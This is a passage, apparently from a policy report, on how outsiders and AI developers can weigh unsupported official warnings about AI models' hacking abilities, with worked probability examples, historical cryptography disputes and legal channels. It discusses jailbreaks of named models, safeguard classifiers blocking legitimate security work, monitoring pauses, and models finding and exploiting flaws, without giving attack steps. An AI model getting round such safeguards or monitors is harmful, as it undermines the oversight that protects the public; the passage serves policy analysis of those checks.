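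Such a proof covers only the program and the rule in the calculation, so if the calculation omits a protection that real users have switched on, the exploit may fail against them. The proof also doesn't show whether the flaw is new, whether a model or a person found it, or how many attempts failed. Galois's proof, for example, concerned a flaw that was already public. Even a proof that a particular model wrote the exploit wouldn't establish uplift, because it includes no comparison with people working without that model.

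### Which method answers which question

The three questions below need separate answers. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was real, for example, but apparently gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models.

| Method | Is the finding real? | Is it new? | Does it materially help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No; it proves only that the text existed by a certain date | It can show who had the finding by that date, once opened | No |
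| Coordinated disclosure, followed by a fix | Usually yes | Often, because the maker can check its own records | No; a fix doesn't show that anyone could have used the flaw |
| Confidential expert review | Yes, if the expert can reproduce it | Partly; the expert may not know of other secret discoveries | Only if the expert sees a comparison with other tools |
| Replication by a government institute | Yes, for what a model can do in a test | Yes, if older models fail the same test | Partly; a full answer needs a trial with people |
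| Unclassified summary with a classified annex | Only readers with clearance can check | Only readers with clearance can check | Only if the annex includes a comparison |
| Briefing to an oversight committee | Weak support, unless staff read the test records | Rarely | Rarely |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the exact program and rule in the proof | No | No |

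## How much should an outsider believe an unsupported warning?

Most ways of checking secret evidence need the cooperation of whoever holds it. When officials warn about a model and offer nothing to check, outsiders still have to decide how far to believe them. The warning is itself evidence, because officials are more likely to give one when the danger is real. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely they are to give a warning when the danger is real than when it isn't.

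### From a starting belief to a new one

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After new evidence,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

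In an invented example, officials warn that a new model can break into well-defended office buildings by itself. An outsider who follows the public tests gave this claim a 20% chance before the warning. The outsider thinks officials would issue such a warning with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false, since officials sometimes misread a test or repeat a rumour. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, so

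new odds = 0.25 × 2.67 = 0.67,

which is a probability of 0.67/1.67, or 40%. The warning has doubled the outsider's belief, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

Silence from officials would also have been evidence. On the same assumptions, they would have stayed silent with probability 0.2 if the claim were true and 0.7 if it were false, so their silence would have lowered the outsider's belief to about 7%. Anyone who would have taken silence as a sign of a cover-up can't also treat the warning as proof.

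These inputs are guesses, and reasonable people will choose different ones. The table shows how much the choice matters.

| Belief before the warning | After it, if the ratio is 1.2 | If the ratio is 2.67 | If the ratio is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 12% | 34% |
| 20% | 23% | 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 91% |

If two people write their guesses down, they can at least see what they disagree about. One may trust the officials less, or may have started from a different view of what models can do.

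An outsider should base their starting belief on public evidence, so a modest claim can start much higher than a dramatic one. For example, software makers' fixes and published tests already show that the best models find flaws quickly. An outsider might give that claim a 95% chance before hearing from any official, and an official's unsupported warning would raise it only to 98%.

Readers can easily let their confidence in the modest claim spill over to a dramatic one, such as Senator Warner's about classified systems.

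### Six signatures on one briefing

Now suppose that six agency heads sign the warning about office buildings, much as six signed the Five Eyes statement. If each agency had tested the model separately, the outsider could multiply by the ratio six times:

0.25 × 2.67^6 ≈ 90.

Odds of 90 to 1 equal a probability of about 99%. But if all six officials read the same briefing and none of their agencies tested anything, the outsider has learned only that the briefing exists, and their belief should stay near 40%.

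Many real cases fall in between, because a signatory may know enough to spot a bad briefing. Suppose that once the first official has signed, each of the other five would sign with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.90 if it were false. Each of their signatures then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, and the five together have a ratio of about 1.3. This raises the outsider's belief from 40% to 47%, far below 99%.

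It is therefore more useful to know how many separate observations the signatures are based on than how many agencies signed. An outsider can ask whether each agency ran its own test, and whether anyone who saw the results declined to sign.

### What makes a source worth more

Five things about a source change the ratio: its access to the evidence, its competence, its record, its interest in the outcome and what it would lose by being wrong. Most of them do so by changing the chance of a false alarm. Someone who ran the test might warn with probability 0.8 if the claim were true but only 0.08 if it were false, a ratio of 10, which would raise the outsider's belief from 20% to 71%. A warning from a source that rarely gives one can be just as informative, since probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 also give a ratio of 10.

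The competence of the person giving the warning matters because someone who has never written an exploit can mistake a crash for a break-in. Their track record helps only if somebody has counted the warnings that didn't come true as well as those that did. Officials who speak under their own names have more reason than anonymous ones to check their claims first.

Interests can push a source either way:

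| Source | What it may know | Why it might warn too readily | Why it might stay quiet or play a danger down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency | Secret tests and intercepted messages | The public may blame it more for a missed attack than for a false alarm | It wants to protect its sources, or to use the flaw itself |
| Model developer | Full tests of its own model, and customers' activity | A dangerous model sounds like a capable one | It could lose sales or face restrictions |
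| Rival developer | Tests of the released model, and its own models for comparison | Restrictions would hurt a competitor | The same restrictions could reach its own models |
| Security vendor | Attacks on its customers | Frightened customers buy more | It may have to admit that its product missed an attack |

A warning that could hurt its source deserves extra weight. When a developer reports that its own model broke into a stranger's network, it is admitting something embarrassing that it had reasons to hide. But when it says a jailbreak of its product is minor, the assurance serves its own interests and deserves as much skepticism as a vendor's warning.

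A source with a stake in a warning can still be right. If a vendor would issue the warning whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning leaves an outsider's belief unchanged. A source's stake also matters less when outsiders can repeat the work. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had a motive to find GLM-5.3 dangerous, but anyone who obtains the same model can run similar tests.

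### The encryption warning of December 2026

Outsiders faced this question on 2 December 2026, when three US government bodies issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. They were ONCD (the White House cyber office), the NSA, and CISA (which helps civilian organisations defend themselves). According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the three bodies said AI companies had reported new findings that affect the security of some current cryptography. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

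Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affected. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the push that day, as did the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

That made twelve organisations. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had made the discoveries, each finding weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. So only two of the twelve had produced the findings behind the warning. The other six companies had endorsed faster migration, which they could favour without having seen any of the research.

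Two separate discoveries are still better evidence than one. Outsiders have only the companies' word that the discoveries were separate, but the government had both reports and took them seriously.

The official wording left readers unsure how worried to be. The NSA's release described "a significant threat", while the joint statement issued the same day said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The two statements can both be true, because a threat may be serious for a few systems now, or for many systems later, without being immediate and widespread at once.

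With so little information available, some people connected the warning to the wrong research. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked it to work that Anthropic had just published on lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. OpenAI and Anthropic later said that their undisclosed findings don't affect those standards. The official advice had already suggested this, since agencies would be unlikely to urge a faster move to standards they had just learned were weak. On 4 December, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguished the published lattice research from the secret findings.

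Soghoian also noted that academic cryptographers had said almost nothing. He understood that those who knew about the evidence had promised secrecy, so their silence did not indicate whether it was remarkable. Silence from experts who had seen the evidence and were free to discuss it might suggest that they found it unremarkable.

Comments from vendors also added little. The chief security officer of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing encryption, told Otto that the alert was the latest reason to start migrating now. That may be good advice, but a company in that business would probably have given it anyway.

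The two companies' actions are more persuasive. The Rupture Brief reports that both moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google had set itself a target of 2029, and the federal deadline is 2030. Hurrying such a change is expensive, and outsiders can check in mid-2027 whether the companies did it. The decision is strong evidence that they believe their own findings, and somewhat weaker evidence that the findings are as serious as they believe.

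On 5 December, an outsider had good reason to think that models had found real weaknesses in some cryptography in use, but no comparable reason to think that attackers could read ordinary internet traffic. On 8 December, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that fits the narrower belief. According to the report, the weakness was in one version of a widely used method, and exploiting it would not take a quantum computer.

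### How intelligence agencies express doubt

Intelligence agencies have written rules for expressing uncertainty. The US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. *Analytic Standards* tells analysts to describe what affects the quality of their sources, including access, expertise, motivation and possible bias. Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions, consider other explanations, and say when a judgement has changed. Where appropriate, they should name the signs that would change it again.

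Analysts also have to use fixed terms for probability. Britain has its own scale, the Probability Yardstick, described in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The ranges are approximate and have gaps between them.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
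| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The outsider in the invented example ended at 40%. An American analyst would have to call that "unlikely", while a British one would call it "a realistic possibility", and the two phrases would lead to very different headlines.

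A probability describes how likely a claim is to be true, and confidence describes how solid the basis for that probability is. Someone who has watched a coin land 10,000 times and someone who has just been handed it may both give heads a 50% chance. The first has high confidence in that estimate, while the second has low confidence and could change it after a few tosses.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. ODNI forbids American analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, a hurried reader of "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

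The outsider should have low confidence in the 40% estimate, because it depends on guesses about how officials behave and one thorough expert review could change it to 5% or 90%.

Congress demanded better statements of uncertainty in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. But the 2007 version of the directive didn't define confidence levels, and researchers at the National Intelligence University found that agencies used the term inconsistently as a result.

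The US directive covers analytic products, which usually don't include press releases or notices to companies, but an agency could still use the same language in public. It could say that a model can very likely exploit a certain class of flaw, and then, in a separate sentence, that its confidence in this judgement is low because it has seen only one test. This wouldn't reveal a source or an attack. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also call for including contradictory information where it significantly affects a judgement, and a public warning could at least mention that such information exists.

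### How earlier security claims turned out

Past disputes over official claims about cryptography show officials deserving trust in some cases and suspicion in others.

In the 1970s the US government adopted DES, a cipher designed at IBM, as a national standard. The NSA was involved in changing the tables that scramble the data, and nobody explained why, so outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed in 1994 that the team had known of the attack twenty years earlier. They had chosen the tables to resist it and kept their reasons secret after discussions with the NSA.

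But DES also had a key of only 56 bits, down from 128 in an earlier IBM design. The agency's critics were wrong about the tables, but they also warned, correctly, that a rich attacker could try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a key this way in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

NIST and the NSA released Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of producing the random numbers that encryption needs, as a standard in 2005–2006 "with very little explanation", according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that someone who knew the secret numbers used to choose its constants might be able to predict its output. NIST answered that there was no evidence that anyone had those numbers. That was a weak reassurance, because NIST might well have had no evidence even if the NSA did have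 them.

In 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Leaks like that are rare. *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, which covers a related suspicion about the NSA, points out that some innocent explanation nearly always roughly fits. Investigators therefore look for a pattern of unlikely coincidences, and each independent one multiplies the odds that the suspicion is right.

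A third dispute was over whether the public could debate such matters at all. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed national policy on cryptography. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances. The committee concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified material, although such material mattered in particular operations. This conclusion helps answer an official who says that critics would agree if they knew the secrets. It applies less well to a claim about what one model did in one test, because that claim depends on the kind of detail the committee excluded from its conclusion.

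The most recent case went in the NSA's favour. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which protect much of today's internet traffic. Their parameters came from "seed" numbers that the NSA had supplied without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people suspected that the NSA had tried huge numbers of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about.

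*Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) predicted that finding the source of the seeds would deal this theory "a pretty devastating blow". In October 2026 a team at Anthropic found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with a separate program.

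The discovery counts against a backdoor because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Suppose that the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates for each. That gives

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2^30 choices.

The main technique critics had proposed relied on about 2^70 choices, roughly a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules that technique out, although nobody has explained why about half of the valid seeds never appeared in the standard. The finding doesn't show that the curves are free of accidental flaws, so the weakness reported in December is a separate question.

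These cases are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. People remember them because they were long disputes with surprising endings, and would hardly remember a routine warning that proved correct. To estimate how often official warnings are right, someone would have to list every warning from a given period and check whether each one was correct.

Three of the disputes were also about whether officials had secretly weakened something they called safe, but a warning that something is dangerous involves different motives. The NSA reads foreign communications, which weak encryption can make easier, so calling for stronger encryption goes against that interest. Sceptics can reply that the agency might be steering people towards standards it knows how to break, as it apparently did with Dual_EC_DRBG. However, outside cryptographers designed and attacked the candidates for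 the post-quantum standards in a public competition, which makes a planted weakness harder to hide, though not impossible.

### When a doubtful claim is worth acting on

Someone who thinks a warning is probably false may still be right to act on it. A measure is worth taking when

p > C / L,

where p is the probability that the claim is true, C is the cost of the measure, and L is the loss that the measure would avert if the claim is true. The figures below, for the warning about office buildings, are invented.

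| Measure | Who pays | Cost | Loss averted if the claim is true | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the door computers faster | One building's owner | $20,000 | $500,000 | 4% |
| Post extra guards for a month | One building's owner | $60,000 | $400,000 | 15% |
| Withdraw the model from all its users for a month | The developer and its customers | $300 million | $400 million | 75% |

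If the claim has a 40% chance of being true, faster patching and extra guards are worthwhile, but the more expensive step of withdrawing the model is not. An official who wrongly treated the six signatories as independent would put the chance at 99% and withdraw a product that should have stayed on sale.

L includes only the loss that the measure prevents. If nine in ten attackers could switch to another model, withdrawing this model would avert $40 million instead of $400 million. The probability needed to justify withdrawal would be 750%, so withdrawal would be a mistake even if the warning were certainly true. That is why the comparison with other models mattered so much in the dispute over Fable 5.

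The advice about encryption in December follows the same logic. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still told businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. These positions are consistent because many organisations will have to make the change anyway, so the only extra burden is making it sooner. That burden is easier to justify for an organisation that must keep secrets for years than for a small shop. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise recommended that organisations with sensitive data or critical systems move quickly and that most others take a measured approach.

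Secrecy makes a warning harder to act on. An operator who doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't replace that one first, and has to guess or treat every system as suspect. People who can't tell whether they are affected may also overreact. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin's price fell from about $59,600 on 1 December to about $43,200 on 5 December, although neither the government nor the companies had said whether elliptic curves, which Bitcoin's signatures depend on, were affected. Other things move the price too, so the warning may not explain the whole fall.

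### Acting too late and trusting too easily

Supporters of an official warning can object that attackers won't wait while outsiders ask for evidence. This is a serious objection for expensive measures, where a mistake in either direction costs hundreds of millions. It doesn't apply to cheap measures, because very little evidence is enough to meet a threshold of 4%.

A short pause with a review can meet much of it. Suppose that withdrawing the model costs $10 million a day, and that a cleared expert could settle within three days whether the claim is true. At 40%, the expected costs over the month are:

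| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 × $400 million | $160 million |
| Withdraw for the month | $300 million, whether or not the claim is true | $300 million |
| Pause for three days, then continue only if the claim is true | 0.4 × $300 million + 0.6 × $30 million | $138 million |

The pause is the best choice here only because officials review the evidence during it. Without that review, they would know no more on the third day than on the first. Urgency is therefore a good reason for a brief order and a fast review, but a poor reason for an order with no end date. If the review were slow or often wrong, the pause could lose its advantage.

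The larger the possible loss, the less probable the attack needs to be to justify withdrawal. If the attack could cost $40 billion, and withdrawal would prevent it, the probability needed falls below 1%, and waiting even three days for a review could be reckless. But the size of the loss is part of the warning and needs evidence too, because otherwise officials could justify any measure by describing a bigger disaster.

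The opposite objection is that deferring to unsupported warnings invites abuse. An official could use one to punish a company, and a developer could use one to get a competitor restricted. Abuse would also make honest officials' warnings less persuasive. If officials who expected to be believed warned about false claims with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the ratio would drop to 1.3, and the next warning would raise the outsider's belief only from 20% to 25%.

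Outsiders who dismiss every warning that lacks public evidence will miss some real dangers, because agencies sometimes learn of dangers through sources they can't reveal. Outsiders can give such a warning provisional weight if the officials behind it accept some risk of being shown wrong. The officials can sign the warning, state a probability, set a date on which any restriction ends unless they renew it, and promise to report later whether the danger was real. If that date passes without a report, outsiders should give the same officials' next warning less weight.

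## What should a developer do with an unsupported warning?

A developer has the model, the logs and the staff to produce its own evidence, while outsiders often have to wait for better evidence to appear. Suppose an official phones a developer and says only that its model can help people open office doors. The developer has to turn this into a claim it can test, and decide what to do in the meantime.

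### From a phone call to a tested claim

The developer should start by asking, in writing, for the least it needs to reproduce the finding:

- which version of the model the testers used, on what date, and with which safeguards on
- what the model did, as a step on the ladder of claims
- what product it was working against, and which defences were running
- the requests and the answers
- how many attempts failed

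Officials can usually share the details behind a warning without naming their source. If the technique itself is secret, they can show it to one of the developer's employees who has a security clearance, or run it themselves and report how often it works before and after a fix. If they share nothing, the developer can still test the model on the kind of task they mentioned. The developer should also keep a copy of the current model and safeguards and save the relevant logs, because a later update could make the finding impossible to reproduce.

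The developer should next run the same tasks with the safeguards on, with the reported technique, and with the safeguards off. It should then try the technique on harder tasks, which Anthropic's published account of the Amazon finding does not report doing. A team that did not build the safeguards should run the tests, because the people who built them have a reason to hope the technique fails. If officials withheld the exact wording, a failure to reproduce the finding is weak evidence against it.

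The developer should then give older, rival and open-weight models the same tasks and the same number of attempts. Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can withdraw them.

With those results, the developer can grade the finding's severity, using criteria such as Anthropic's. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. But confirming an unsupported warning may take days. Until then, the developer can give the warning two grades, one for its most likely meaning and one for the worst meaning consistent with the evidence. If both grades call for the same measure, the developer can take it immediately. If they differ, the developer can use a temporary measure in the meantime.

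The developer should choose the narrowest measure that deals with the problem and that it can easily reverse:

| Measure | Who bears the cost | How easily the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for the technique and review the accounts that use it | Few users, apart from some loss of privacy | At once |
| Block the technique | Users whose harmless requests look similar | At once |
| Send a whole class of requests to a weaker model | Most defenders who do that kind of work | At once, though some may have switched to a rival |
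| Allow that class only for vetted users | Defenders who can't get approval, or can't wait for it | Slowly, once customers have gone through vetting |
| Withdraw the model | Every user | Slowly, if customers have rebuilt their products around another model |

Broader measures require a higher probability that the warning is true. The developer should set a date when any measure it adopts will end unless new evidence supports keeping it.

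An outsider should then check the fix, with access to the old and new safeguards, freedom to vary the technique, and a set of legitimate tasks. Without the legitimate tasks, a filter that blocked every request would pass the check.

Finally, the developer should publish the claim it received, what it could reproduce, how the other models performed, and what users lost because of the fix. It can leave out the technique until the fix is in place, or for longer if the technique also works on other companies' models. It should include the detail least favourable to itself, which Anthropic left out of its first statement in June.

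### What a tighter safeguard costs

In an invented example, a model receives 100,000 requests about computer security each day, of which 100 are harmful. The developer is considering two ways to tighten its classifier:

| Classifier | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Legitimate requests blocked, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 90 | 1,998 |
| Current version plus a filter for the reported technique | 96 | 2,298 |
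| Stricter setting for all security requests | 99 | 4,995 |

The filter stops 6 more harmful requests and blocks 300 more legitimate ones, or 50 for each harmful request stopped. The stricter setting stops only 3 more harmful requests than the filter and blocks another 2,697 legitimate ones, or 899 for each additional harmful request stopped.

If a blocked request costs a defender $5 in lost time, the filter is worthwhile when stopping a harmful request prevents more than $250 of damage on average. The stricter setting has to prevent more than $4,495 of damage for each extra harmful request it stops. If half the people whose harmful requests are blocked can get the same help from another model, both figures double. A blocked request may also cost defenders more than $5, since a door maker that can't get help repairing its software may leave its doors vulnerable to thieves.

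A developer doesn't know exactly which requests are harmful, but it can estimate how many harmful ones it blocks and how many it allows by having people review random samples of blocked and allowed requests.

Anthropic's June classifier change was the narrower kind of measure, aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic reported a block rate of over 99%. It also reported more false alarms in routine coding and debugging but didn't say how many, so outsiders can't calculate the trade-off. These added to earlier false alarms, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a much larger safety margin than any previous model.

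OpenAI gave a similarly one-sided account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warns of more friction for legitimate users than the company ultimately wants, including for some work unrelated to security, but doesn't say how much. Both companies could run a fixed set of legitimate security tasks before and after each change to their safeguards and publish the share blocked each time.

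Vetting users reduces the burden of restrictions on those who pass. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced security abilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. This approach helps established security companies more than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software and has no employer to vouch for them.

### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

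Some developers have rules that require them to act before anyone has proved a danger. These rules, often called frontier safety frameworks, set capability thresholds and the protections a model needs once it reaches them. A cautious developer also applies the protections when its tests can't rule out that the model has reached a threshold.

Suppose a door-opening model needs extra protections unless its success rate is below 10%. If it fails all ten test attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, so the developer has to apply the protections. The model would have to fail 29 times in a row to bring the upper limit below 10%. Under this rule, uncertainty counts against release, which gives the developer a reason to run better tests.

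OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds for cybersecurity. "High" covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

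OpenAI began planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*). It released the first model that it "treated as" High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on preliminary results, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

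OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and described a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's newest models. It also said that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. The threshold was only part of the reason for the disruption. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, while both the incident and the model's possible Critical rating delayed Astra's release.

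On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. By then it had better evidence. Worried that Astra might have seen the answers to ExploitBench, OpenAI had built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. AISI's later result on Zero Energy also suggests that the caution was justified.

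OpenAI applies the same reasoning to alarms from its monitoring. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

This kind of rule has weaknesses. A developer with poor tests can't rule out anything, so its "Critical" label may reflect ignorance more than danger. The developer also sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides when the safeguards are good enough. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's framework let the company consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

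OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, proposes a stricter approach, requiring developers to document why training is safe before continuing any major run of this kind. The company describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

A developer that announces its model may be too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is very capable. In *Meta pinned its model breakout on Irregular*, Scott cites Futurism's view that companies benefit from portraying their models as real threats. Scott adds that "cannot rule out" is not a finding, and notes that OpenAI had promoted Astra's mathematical results only days before pausing work on it.

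Scott was right to object to the wording of 7 August, but OpenAI's September evidence and AISI's tests have since made his objection out of date. An announcement can help sales and still be true. Readers can give more weight to actions against the developer's commercial interest, such as delaying a valuable product, than to the word "critical". OpenAI says its new security work caused "great cost and delays", but it didn't publish an amount. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging some releases, but neither was stopping.

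A developer that wants people to believe its warning can let an outside institute test the model and publish the result, whatever it is.

### Where to take a warning

The main US framework comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says this part does not authorise a mandatory licence.

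*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the framework that puts this into practice was still unpublished in mid-October. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies had seen the final text at a meeting but couldn't copy it. Sources also said it was unclear how to engage the government or who reviews the models, so a developer with an urgent warning may not know whom to call.

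The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle, which launched in July. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) says it coordinates repairs but cannot order them. Anyone can report a flaw through its web platform, anonymously if they wish, according to the law firm Steptoe. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

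The right channel depends on what the warning is about:

| Channel | What a developer can take there | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pre-release framework | A new closed model, before release | Unpublished rules; no process for public incident reports |
| Gold Eagle | Flaws in software that a model has found | Its job is software flaws, so a jailbreak belongs elsewhere |
| CAISI and AISI | A model and its safeguards, for testing | Voluntary; the institutes may not publish the results |
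| Jailbreak reporting programmes | Findings from outside researchers | The developer judges reports about its own product |

CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and already worked with Anthropic. AISI also tests some models before release. But Gizmodo relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. A developer can still use a private check to find out whether its fix works, though the result does little to convince anyone else.

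Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems, to collect possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to staff its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a similar 24-hour response programme and is working with other companies on a common rating for jailbreaks.

Developers should check their legal position before sharing information. K&L Gates (2026), another law firm, noted in July that the core US legal protections for sharing cyber information were authorised only until 30 September 2026. In the European Union, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to regulators.

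### Contesting an order that gives no reasons

There is little precedent for challenging an order like the one against Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. A company would usually challenge an agency's decision in court as arbitrary, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review.

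A developer could still argue that the department exceeded its powers. Just Security describes the power to send private letters as covering activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary use of a coding assistant seems to fall well outside that. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that export controls normally target defined uses, while this order suspended a whole model for all foreign nationals. However, courts tend to defer to the government on national security.

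A developer could also argue that an order violated its constitutional right to due process. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a company that the president had ordered, on security grounds, to sell its wind farms. The court held that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, although the law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. A developer would have to show that the order took away its property in a comparable way, and winning might not help much if all the important evidence was classified.

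The third argument is about free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting access to a model through its programming interface would be a prior restraint, meaning a government block on speech before it happens. US courts rarely allow prior restraints, but how they would treat a model's output is unsettled.

Timing may matter more than any of these arguments. The controls lasted 18 days, and most lawsuits take far longer, although a judge can temporarily suspend an order within days. A company may also hesitate to sue the department that can restore its product. Anthropic negotiated instead, and according to the Atlantic Council, the letter lifting the controls said the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Because the talks were private, the next developer can't tell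 which steps persuaded the officials.

Companies have even less to contest when officials make a request instead of giving an order. RANE (2026) reports that in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Fable 5 order had made such requests "voluntary" in name only. Just Security says courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute, but when a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a court to block.

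### What officials owe in return

An official who asks a developer to act on secret evidence should at least put the claim in writing. For the office building's door software, the notice could read: "We think it very likely that version 3 of your model, with its safeguards on, can find flaws in this make of door software. Our confidence is low because only one team has tested this, and only once. We will review this request on 30 June." The developer then knows what to test, and the notice does not identify a source or describe an attack.

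In an emergency, officials can phone first and send the notice the next day. If the reasons are classified, officials can put them in an annex for staff with clearance.

The developer also needs an answer when it sends back its results. In its *Vulnerability disclosure policy*, CISA promises people who report flaws in the website where governments register .gov addresses that it will acknowledge the report within three business days, confirm the flaw if it can, and be as open as possible about anything that delays a repair. Officials who restrict a model could accept the same duties towards its developer.

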